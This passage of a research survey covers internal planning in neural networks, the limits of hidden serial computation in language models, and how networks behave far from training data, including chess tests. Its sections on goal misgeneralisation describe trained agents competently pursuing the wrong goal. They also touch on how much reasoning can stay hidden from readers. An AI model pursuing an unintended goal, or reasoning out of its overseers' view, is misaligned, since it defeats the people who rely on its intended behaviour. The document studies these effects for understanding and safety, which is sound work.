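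Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to read, for each square, which way the network would later push a box off it. Together, these readings traced routes from boxes to targets before the network had made the moves. To try to change the plan, the researchers built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 where a box could. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers altered its internal numbers to mean "never" on the short route and to point towards the start of the long one.

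| Intervention | Took the long route | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Player's path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Changing the plan changed what the network did many moves later, which shows that it acts on the plan. The results don't show how it arrived at the plan, and the levels were simple ones made for the experiment.

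In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a classifier that predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead on difficult standard levels. When they altered the network's plan, its next move changed as intended in about half of cases, or in 82.5% if any harmless change of direction counted as a success.

The network also sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level, although every step carried a small penalty. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network seems to have learned to circle to gain time for more computation on levels that need it. Still, the researchers found no sign that it scored several complete plans and chose the best, and they concluded, with low confidence,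 that it does not search in that sense.

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights and found that it builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. A wall or other obstacle produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can take over. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This is closer to search than the earlier study suggested, although the network chooses between pieces of routes rather than whole plans.

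The clearest sign of a general procedure is that it works on levels larger than those used in training, which all measured 10 × 10 squares. The researchers got the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, for which it could not have stored an answer, by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

### Language models without written reasoning

Language models can also take more than one step before they write anything. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model activated features for Texas, and these led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state to find the capital. They also found a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, which looks more like a stored association.

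A famous city and its state capital appear together in many texts, so a better test uses facts that nobody would have combined. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested models with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three, while GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered about 10% of the two-fact questions. With four facts, every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance.

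Greenblatt had also measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve immediately. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a competent school competitor three and a half minutes. This figure is rough because a model estimated the human times. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling about every nine months, and would reach around nine minutes by late 2026 if that continued.

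Adding meaningless text, such as a count from 1 to 300, before the answer raised Opus 4.5's score on a set of competition problems from 45% to 51%. The filler contains no reasoning, but the model processes every token of it, which may provide room for extra calculation. The filler may instead only make the model treat the question as one that needs a careful answer. Either way, filler allows more calculation in parallel but not a longer chain of steps, because each token still goes through the same number of layers.

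### How many steps fit

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the steps in the longest chain of simple operations that a model can complete between readable tokens, where each operation depends on the result of the one before. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four pairs can be added at once, then two pairs of sums, then the final pair.

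For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the chain has at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

steps, where T is the number of tokens of text. At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a limit of 4,490. These are upper bounds, since a shorter chain might give the same results.

The definition has to limit circuit size, because a very shallow circuit can compute any function if it may contain a table of the right output for every possible input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore consider only circuits of a reasonable size relative to the network. This usually rules out such a table, which would be impossibly large.

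Some tasks probably need more steps than a single forward pass allows. If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, an ordinary computer can solve some problems in reasonable time that a shallow circuit of reasonable size can't. One such problem is planning a series of actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. A fixed network can still solve small or easy cases, but the result limits how far its methods can extend.

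The limit also depends on the model's design. A recurrent network passes results from token to token, so its chain of steps can grow in proportion to the text's length. Text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage over several rounds, are harder to classify. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 23,571 steps for one such model if people can read its drafts between rounds, close to the 21,235 for a comparable ordinary model. If they can't, the hidden chain could be up to about 48 times as long, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses a stricter definition that would count all language diffusion models as having long hidden chains.

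### A game with no shortcut

AI safety researchers have debated whether a large enough set of learned rules of thumb could match search at any task. One proposed counterexample is a game based on SHA-256, a hash function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits.

The game starts with an empty string. Two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to the end, and after each turn the string is replaced by its hash. Player 1 wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns.

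In a version with a single turn, player 1 should choose B, because the hash of "A" begins 0101 and the hash of "B" begins 1101. The only known way to find this out is to compute the hashes. With ten turns there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible endings. Minimax would compute 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 hashes and carry the results back to the first move.

A table handles this version of the game easily. The game always starts from the same string, so a player has to choose a move in only 1,023 positions. A network could memorise the best move in each, just as image classifiers memorised 50,000 random labels.

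Now suppose the game has one player and starts from a random string of 256 bits. The possible starts number about 10⁷⁷, too many for any table, and similar strings have unrelated hashes, so a stored result for a similar string doesn't help. If the hashes behave like coin flips, random play wins half the time. A player who computes both results of the last move wins 75% of games. Looking ahead over the last two moves takes 6 hashes and wins 94%, and looking ahead over the last three takes 14 hashes and wins 99.6%.

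A network could match these results only by computing hashes internally. One hash of a short string takes 64 rounds, each using the result of the one before, so a line of ten moves takes 640 rounds. Someone might be able to set a network's weights by hand to do part of this, but training would be unlikely to find such weights, because a calculation that is almost right gives no better answer than a guess.

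The game is artificial. In more realistic tasks such as chess or Sokoban, similar positions often call for similar moves, so training on some positions can help with others. A network without a table could also match search by carrying out the search itself. The game's 1,024 lines are independent, so a wide enough network could follow them all in parallel, computing only the ten hashes within each line in sequence.

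More generally, a fixed circuit with on the order of t² parts can reproduce any program that runs for t steps. A circuit for a thousand-step search would need roughly a million parts, compared with 10⁷⁷ entries for a table of every starting string. The circuit would give the same answers as the search, even in states never seen before. If the game became longer, though, the search program could keep running, while the circuit would run out of layers.

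## What a network outputs far from its training data

A network that has learned a general procedure can answer some new inputs correctly. It still returns an answer for the others, although by the third step of the table-lookup argument it should have none, because a new state has no entry in the table.

A network may still give the right answer far from its training data. Its output may also continue a trend in a straight line, drift towards an average, serve the wrong goal or, as in some chess tests, be close to random. Most experiments on this question used image classifiers or simple video games and date from 2018 to 2023. They explain how each kind of output arises, but not how often each occurs in current language models.

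### New inputs almost always lie outside the training data

A common view is that networks do well when they interpolate between training examples and badly when they extrapolate beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, examined this view using a standard geometric definition. A network interpolates when a new input lies in the *convex hull* of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. For numbers on a line, the hull runs from the smallest to the largest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

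An image with hundreds of pixels is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and each dimension gives a new point another chance to fall outside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose there are 999 training examples, each with 1,000 independent measurements. On each measurement, a new example has a 2 in 1,000 chance of setting a record, high or low. The chance that it sets at least one record is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Any record puts it outside the hull, and an example with no records can still lie outside if it combines its values in an unusual way.

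For points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, a theorem from 1988 gives the approximate number of training points at which new points begin to fall inside the hull:

N = 2^(d/2) / d

With 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion. With 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, it is about 10¹¹⁵.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which are not spread evenly. They used a trained network that represents each image by 512 internal numbers. With only 10 of these numbers, 90% to 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, 14% or fewer did. Such networks still classify most new images correctly, so an input's position outside the training data can't by itself explain a failure.

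Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that counting dimensions this way is misleading. For example, if the training points are at 0° and 90° on a circle of radius 1, a test point at 45° is halfway between them by angle. But its coordinates, (0.71, 0.71), put it off the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it is outside the hull.

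Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of several image classifiers to eight or even four, with little loss of accuracy. In this smaller space, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training data. But compression can move a point inside the hull that was outside it before. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that common methods for plotting data in two dimensions place some corners of a high-dimensional cube among the others, although no corner lies in the hull of the rest.

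Bonnasse-Gahot also found that an image's distance to the nearest training example predicted errors more reliably than whether the image fell inside the hull. The comparison was possible because, with 16 numbers per image, about half of the test images fell outside the hull. The network was likely to label an image correctly if it was close to a training example, even outside the hull, and was more likely to mislabel a distant image, even inside it.

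This supports Chollet's view that networks cope with inputs close to familiar ones. It also makes novelty a matter of degree, whereas a key is either in a hash map or not. The distances were between the network's internal representations of images, so two images that are close for one network may be far apart for another.

### Continuing in a straight line

The earlier example network, with two ReLU units, computed y = 7 − x for every input x above 3. If its training inputs had all been between 0 and 4, it would still return −93 for an input of 100. Any network of this kind follows a straight line far enough out in each direction, because no more units switch on or off.

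Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond that range. The lines fitted with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. They also proved a version of the result for very wide two-layer networks trained in tiny steps:

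[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β as t grows

Here v is a direction from the origin, t is the distance along v, h is a further step, and β is a fixed slope. The gap between the two sides shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

Suppose a network has learned y = x² for inputs from −3 to 3. The curve's slope at 3 is 6, so the network might continue in a straight line at that slope. At x = 10 it would then return 9 + 6 × 7 = 51 instead of 100.

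When the true relationship is a straight line, the continuation can be correct at any distance, but only if the training data covers every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one of the input numbers never varied in training or when some were always positive. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A network trained on it may misidentify camels elsewhere.

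A designer can also make a network extrapolate correctly on a nonlinear problem by building the nonlinear step into its structure. The shortest distance to a town, for example, is the smallest sum of the distance to a neighbouring town and the length of the connecting road. If the network's structure takes the minimum, the learned part only has to add, which is a linear task. With suitable designs and training data, Xu and colleagues obtained good predictions on road-like graphs whose sizes and lengths did not occur in training. A network can therefore be right very far from its training data if the way it extrapolates suits the problem.

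### Confidence that grows with distance

The same straight lines can make a classifier more confident as it moves away from anything it has learned. A classifier computes a score f for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

Suppose a network's scores for two classes are α and 0.5α when its input is multiplied by α. At α = 1, the first class has a probability of 62%. Raising α to 10 widens the gap between the scores from 0.5 to 5 and raises that probability to 99.3%.

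Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in almost every direction, the probability a ReLU network gives one class approaches 100% as the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, provided that no two classes have exactly the same slopes. They also multiplied images of random noise until a network gave one class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

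Most of these enlarged inputs are no longer images, because their pixel values exceed the permitted maximum. The theorem doesn't directly cover real images, whose pixel values are limited, but confidence was often high on those too. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the kinds it had learned, 80% on photographs of house numbers and about 83% on noise. None of its ten classes could be right for the house numbers or the noise.

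A different design avoids the problem. In a radial basis function network, each class's score is a sum over the training examples x₁, x₂ and so on:

f_k(x) = a_k1 × e^(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + a_k2 × e^(−γ‖x − x₂‖²) + …

a and γ are fixed after training. Each term shrinks towards zero as x moves away from its example, so every score is close to zero when x is far from all the examples. With ten classes, each class then gets a probability of about 10%, which is the closest any of these classifiers comes to the equivalent of a failed table lookup.

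Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to give low confidence on noise and slightly altered noise. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell from 80% to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a similar photo collection with different classes. Training on noise therefore did not carry over to every other kind of unfamiliar input.

### Drifting towards a constant answer

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs whose numbers grow without limit. When the numbers stay in their usual range but the content is unfamiliar, the output often becomes more cautious instead. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that it tends to drift towards the best constant answer. This is the answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to give the same one to every input:

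f* = argmin over f of (1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + … + L(f, y_N)]

N is the number of training examples, the y's are the correct answers, and L is the loss. With squared error, f* is the average of the correct answers, so if those are the ages 20, 30 and 70, f* is 40. For an ordinary classifier, f* is the share of each class in the training data. If 70% of the training pictures show cats and 30% dogs, f* is 70% cat and 30% dog.

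Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text. In one test, a network trained on photographs of objects had to classify sketches of them. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, the researchers trained a separate small classifier to distinguish them from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the main network's outputs generally were to f*.

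Researchers traced what determines the output for unfamiliar inputs in networks trained on digits and photographs. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds constants, called biases. The weights respond strongly to patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so it produces a weaker signal, which fades further in later layers. As the signal fades, the biases, which are the same for every input, come to dominate the output.

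Suppose a network estimates a person's age as 40 plus a signal, which ranges from −30 to +30 for familiar faces. If blurring reduces the signal to a tenth of its strength, every estimate falls between 37 and 43. Kang and colleagues also calculated what their networks would output if a late layer received no signal, and the result was close to f*.

A network's outputs may drift only part of the way towards the best constant answer. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was less confident about house numbers than about photographs of the kind it was trained on, which is consistent with the drift. But its confidence on house numbers still averaged 80%, whereas the best constant answer for ten equally common classes gives each one 10%.

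In some cases the output moved away from f* instead. Adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes calculated to mislead a classifier, produced stronger internal signals than the original images and outputs further from f*. An age-estimating network's outputs drifted towards f* when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but moved away, towards higher ages, when they added speckled noise. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore get a definite answer if it contains a pattern that the network responds to strongly. Kang and colleagues can't yet say in general when outputs will drift towards f*.

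A developer can use the drift by choosing a training task whose best constant answer is a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible response to a picture. Naming the right class earned 1 point, naming a wrong class cost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. With ten equally common classes, naming the same class every time would be right in a tenth of cases, so its average reward would be

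0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5

Abstaining is worth 0, so the default is to abstain. The network can abstain well before its output has drifted all the way to that default. If the predicted reward for the most likely class starts at 1 and moves towards −3.5, it falls below 0 after 22% of the distance (1/4.5).

In tests on four datasets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the correct label in training. Both kinds earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but the reward-predicting networks earned more on unfamiliar ones.

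This gives a network something like a response to a lookup miss without a separate check for one. A developer could connect the "abstain" output to a slower method, as the fourth and fifth steps of the argument require. This setup would fail for inputs that produce a strong signal for the wrong reason.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy that acts over many steps can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

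Researchers trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated video game levels for 200 million steps. The network saw one frame at a time and had no memory. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin.

Some coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so a success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their network on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.5%. The network's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the network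 jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

In every training level, the same actions collected the coin and reached the right-hand end, so both goals fit the training data equally well. A policy that learned to reach the right-hand end would therefore have a perfect training record, and that goal was apparently easier to learn.

More varied training largely solved the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. These networks had seen only a small share of the possible coin positions, but the rule "go to the end" had failed in some of their training levels.

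Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, used the experiment to demonstrate a proprietary method. The method produced two candidate goals from unlabelled images of the new levels, and a person chose between them by looking at two pictures. The network then practised further, guided by the chosen goal, and collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. Because the person's choice supplied only one bit of information, this result suggests that much of what the network had lacked was the right goal.

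Langosco and colleagues ran another test to find out more precisely what their network had learned. The critic, a second output used in training to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the policy had learned to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, but it kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

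The simple rule "move right and avoid obstacles" needs no search through possible futures. *malign generalization without internal search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same point with an imaginary lunar lander. In training, every landing pad is red. The lander could learn three rules, each giving fixed thruster settings for red ground in one position: to the left, to the right or directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, these rules guide the lander skilfully into the crater.

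A commenter objected that a system would probably need some form of optimisation to become capable enough to pose a serious risk. According to the post's reply, the rules can call powerful search programs, such as a route planner, and the fault lies in the rule that chooses among them. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their network searched internally, and they note that goal misgeneralisation can occur without internal search.

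They also trained a network to open chests in a maze using keys. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When they reversed the proportions, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This fits Millidge's prediction that an amortised system will act out of distribution much as it did in training.

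In these games, the policy still produced a move in the new state, without visible confusion. A system that switches to search only when its fast responses look uncertain might never switch, because the policy could assign a high probability to moving right.

### Repeating one mistake

A policy can also get stuck because it gives the same response every time it returns to a state. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, studied this in games where a network trains on a limited set of levels and then plays new ones. One game shows a whole maze from above, and the network has to find its way to a goal.

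In a blog post based on the paper, Ghosh (2021) explains how a single error can ruin the attempt. Suppose the policy has no memory and always picks the move it rates highest. If that move runs into a wall, the position does not change, so the network receives the same input and picks the same move again. The policy could also step back and forth between two positions forever.

Training doesn't discourage this. In a maze the network has practised on, it can learn the right move in every position, so the highest-scoring policy never needs a second choice. The problem appears only in new mazes, where the preferred move is sometimes wrong.

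Ghosh and colleagues isolated the effect with a guessing game. The network sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. The trained network either got the answer immediately or repeated the same wrong guess.

Suppose that, for a new picture, the chances are 70% that it shows a T-shirt, 20% a coat and 10% a dress, and that the game stops after 20 guesses. Three ways of playing give these results:

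- Always guessing "T-shirt" loses 20 points in 30% of games, an average of 6.
- Guessing "T-shirt", then "coat", then "dress" loses 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 points on average.
- Guessing at random, with chances proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, loses about 1.6 points on average.

The second method is the best possible but requires a memory of earlier guesses, and the third is the best that works without one. Both take account of the less likely answers, which the trained policy discards.

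Training can make a network perform worse in new situations than it did before training. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard policy on only 50 mazes, its score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained network. An untrained network moves more or less at random, so it can eventually wander out of places where a trained one stays stuck.

A policy should act predictably where it is probably right and vary its moves where it is not, so adding randomness everywhere is not a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues approximated this by training four policies on different, overlapping selections of levels. The combined policy could still choose any move that at least one of the four rated highly. On new levels, it scored clearly better than the standard method in three of four games and about equally well in the fourth. It also avoided the decline on the 50 mazes.

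A stuck policy may be able to recover without deliberate search if it has a short record of failed moves. Tan and Motani's grid program used such a record to penalise actions it had already tried from the same square.

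## Chess tests of recall against generalisation

Chess lets researchers measure how a network's answers change as its inputs become less familiar. The rules are the same in every position, so a network that has learned them could apply them to a board it has never seen. There are about 10⁴³ possible positions, far too many to store. Engines much stronger than any human player can grade every move.

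Researchers can also use chess to estimate what a model has seen when its developer keeps the training data secret. All games start from the same position, so early positions recur thousands of times in published records, but games soon diverge. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) simulated 50 games of strong play and looked up the positions in a database of 2.7 million master games. The share of positions that appeared in the database was high at first, fell quickly and was lowest around move 30.

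Three studies that used chess to test recall against generalisation seem to disagree. In one, a network reached grandmaster level on positions that were mostly new to it. In another, a similar network followed the rules on strange boards but often played poor moves. In the third, leading language models often failed to produce a legal move.

### A chess network trained on an engine's scores

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search program's skill a network could learn. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, score every legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores for about 530 million positions.

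Stockfish measures an advantage in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted into a chance of winning:

win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of 100 centipawns is worth 59%, and one of 500 is worth 86%.

The largest network had 270 million parameters. Given a position and one legal move, it predicted which of 128 equal bands the win percentage would fall into. To choose a move, a program ran the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and played the move with the best prediction. Each prediction was a fast response, and the program did not explore the opponent's replies.

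The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require a sequence of correct moves. Stockfish solved 99.8%. In blitz games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

Exact recall can explain very little of this. About 14.7% of the positions in an ordinary test set had also appeared in training, mostly from openings, but only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a training position. The network could have solved at most those 133 puzzles from memory, and it solved more than 9,400 others. A plain table of the training scores would also be too big for the network to store. With 128 bands, each score takes 7 bits, so the table would need about 107 billion bits. The network could hold about 1 billion, based on the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured.

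Two experiments with smaller networks support the same conclusion. In one, a two-layer network solved 55% of puzzles, while a 16-layer network with the same number of parameters solved 81%. Extra layers let a network compute more steps in sequence, so the gain suggests calculation, perhaps including look-ahead like that in Leela's network. However, a four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one. In the other experiment, a network solved 83% of puzzles when it was shown all positions equally often, but only 50% when it was shown each position as often as it occurred in real games, so variety in training helped more than repetition of common positions.

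The rating calls for more caution than the puzzle score. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299, and chess masters who reviewed its games traced most of those losses to a single tactical blunder in each game. The network also had help from Stockfish, which chose among the network's five best moves whenever the network rated all five above 99%, because the network tended to drift between different ways of winning.

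The new positions in this study came from the same kind of human games as the training data. When Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled, the network's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

### Positions removed from training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, made sure that certain kinds of position were new to the network by removing them from the same collection. They removed every board where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such boards can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. They made up about 0.4% of the data.

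They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move directly. The network chose from 1,968 possible moves in one forward pass, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal one.

| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6 | 67.7 |
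| Extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0 | 22.8 |
| Up to 15 knights and four rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network learned rules that apply beyond the boards it trained on. In the 1,000 puzzles of the kinds removed from its training data, it made four illegal moves. Each moved a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack. The network handled the other 338 boards with pinned pieces correctly.

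The shuffled starting positions of Chess960 are weaker evidence of rule learning. The pawns stand in their usual places, so the usual first pawn moves are always legal. The network played one of these moves in at least 89% of the starts. In 72%, it advanced the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares, both common openings in standard chess, while Stockfish did so in 28%. The network seems to have reused standard openings on boards where other moves were often better, much as other networks fall back on a default answer.

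Agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of move quality because it depends on how many good moves a position has, usually one in a puzzle but several in an opening. On the boards with many knights and rooks, White has dozens of legal moves against a lone king, and many of them may win. Still, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time, so it chose poorly on these boards, even though its moves were usually legal.

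Two sets of whole games gave different results on how well the network adapts. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, where the average player is rated 0, it scored 61% of the points in standard chess, for a rating of 88, and 36% in Chess960, for a rating of −110. On Lichess, however, it was rated 1550 in very fast standard games and 1571 in Chess960.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and patterns, so Chess960 weakens them too, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The opponents may also explain the difference. People were the opponents in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and the average opponent was rated 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. The tournament is better evidence because it used the same opponents throughout, and it shows a real loss of strength.

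The researchers also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network came last against versions of Stockfish adapted to the game. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, even though Black was the side with the new goal. Its input contained only the position, with no information about the new goal. Capturing pieces is a good habit in ordinary chess, and it happened to serve the new goal too.

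The version published in 2026, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, drops "compositionality" from the title. It describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited", a description that fits the results better.

### General language models on random boards

Pleiss and colleagues tested language models that developers had trained for general use. They created three sets of 500 positions:

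- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in the database of master games.
- Near positions come from ten random legal moves by each side and do not appear in the database.
- Random positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to return its best move with a short explanation. The score was the number of centipawns the move lost compared with the engine's best move, capped at 1,000. An illegal move also scored 1,000.

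The researchers first ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which comes close to testing fast responses. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of near positions and 51.6% of random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each made illegal moves in at least 70% of random positions.

The quality of the legal moves fell too. On familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost an average of 26 centipawns, about a quarter of what random legal moves lost. On random positions, none of the GPT models did better than random legal moves.

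In one random position, White was in check but had a pawn one step from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 captured a piece with check. Both moves were illegal because they left White's king under attack, though they look attractive. With more reasoning, GPT-5 detected the check and made a legal capture, but this gave up a winning position. White should have moved the king aside.

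### How much reasoning helped

Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. The losses for minimal reasoning in this table follow from the percentage falls they report.

| Positions | Loss with minimal reasoning | Loss with moderate reasoning | Fall in centipawns | Fall in per cent | Tokens used per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 51 | 12 | about 40 | 77 | 3,426 |
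| Near | 493 | 72 | about 420 | 85 | 11,800 |
| Random | 846 | 299 | about 550 | 65 | 16,953 |

Reasoning reduced the loss by a larger percentage on familiar positions, but by almost 14 times as many centipawns on random ones. This is partly because the loss on familiar positions was only 51 centipawns to begin with, so it could not fall by more than that.

The benefit per token also compares differently in percentages and in centipawns. For every 1,000 tokens, the loss fell by 22.5% (about 12 centipawns) on familiar positions and by 3.8% (about 32 centipawns) on random ones. Pleiss and colleagues use the percentages to argue that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. The centipawn figures could support the opposite claim, that reasoning matters most where memory helps little.

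Another analysis in the paper further weakens the argument from percentages. It uses a different move notation and counts losses only for legal moves. With moderate rather than minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss falls by 65% on both familiar positions (from 26 to 9 centipawns) and random ones (from 537 to 186). The comparison is rough, because GPT-5 found legal moves in only 35% of the random positions with minimal reasoning, against 88% with moderate reasoning. The positions where it found legal moves with minimal reasoning may have been the easier ones.

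Reasoning therefore helped a lot on random boards, but GPT-5 still played far worse there than on familiar ones. A loss of 299 centipawns per move is roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

### Other differences between the boards

The random boards were less familiar, but they also had far more checks. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of familiar positions and 3.4% of near ones. A player in check must get out of it immediately, so most moves are illegal. Depending on the model, positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves on random boards. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 moved illegally in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and 0.9% of those where it was not.

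Checks explain only part of the effect. In positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rose from 32.7% on near boards to 51.7% on random ones, and the other models' rates rose too. But the difference is much smaller than in the overall figures.

The sets may also differ in difficulty. Pleiss and colleagues gave Leela Chess Zero up to two seconds per position, and its average loss ranged from 3.9 centipawns on its best set to 53.7 on its worst. This 14-fold difference is close to GPT-5's 16-fold difference between familiar and random positions with minimal reasoning. Leela learned from standard games, so unfamiliarity could have hurt it as well, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Leela made no illegal moves, but this isn't evidence about its network, because chess engines normally get their legal moves from separate code.

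Pleiss and colleagues regard illegal moves as their strongest evidence, since the rules do not get harder on an unusual board. But the board may get harder to read, because the models received each position as a code that lists the pieces row by row, and an unusual arrangement may break into unfamiliar tokens. The researchers did not test other ways of presenting the board, and they had no human players for comparison.

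Claude's rate of illegal moves on random boards includes answers that were cut off. The researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. Of the 201 answers that reached the limit, 200 were on random boards, one was on a near board and none were on familiar boards. Excluding the cut-off answers lowers the rate on random boards from 72.0% to 54.3%.

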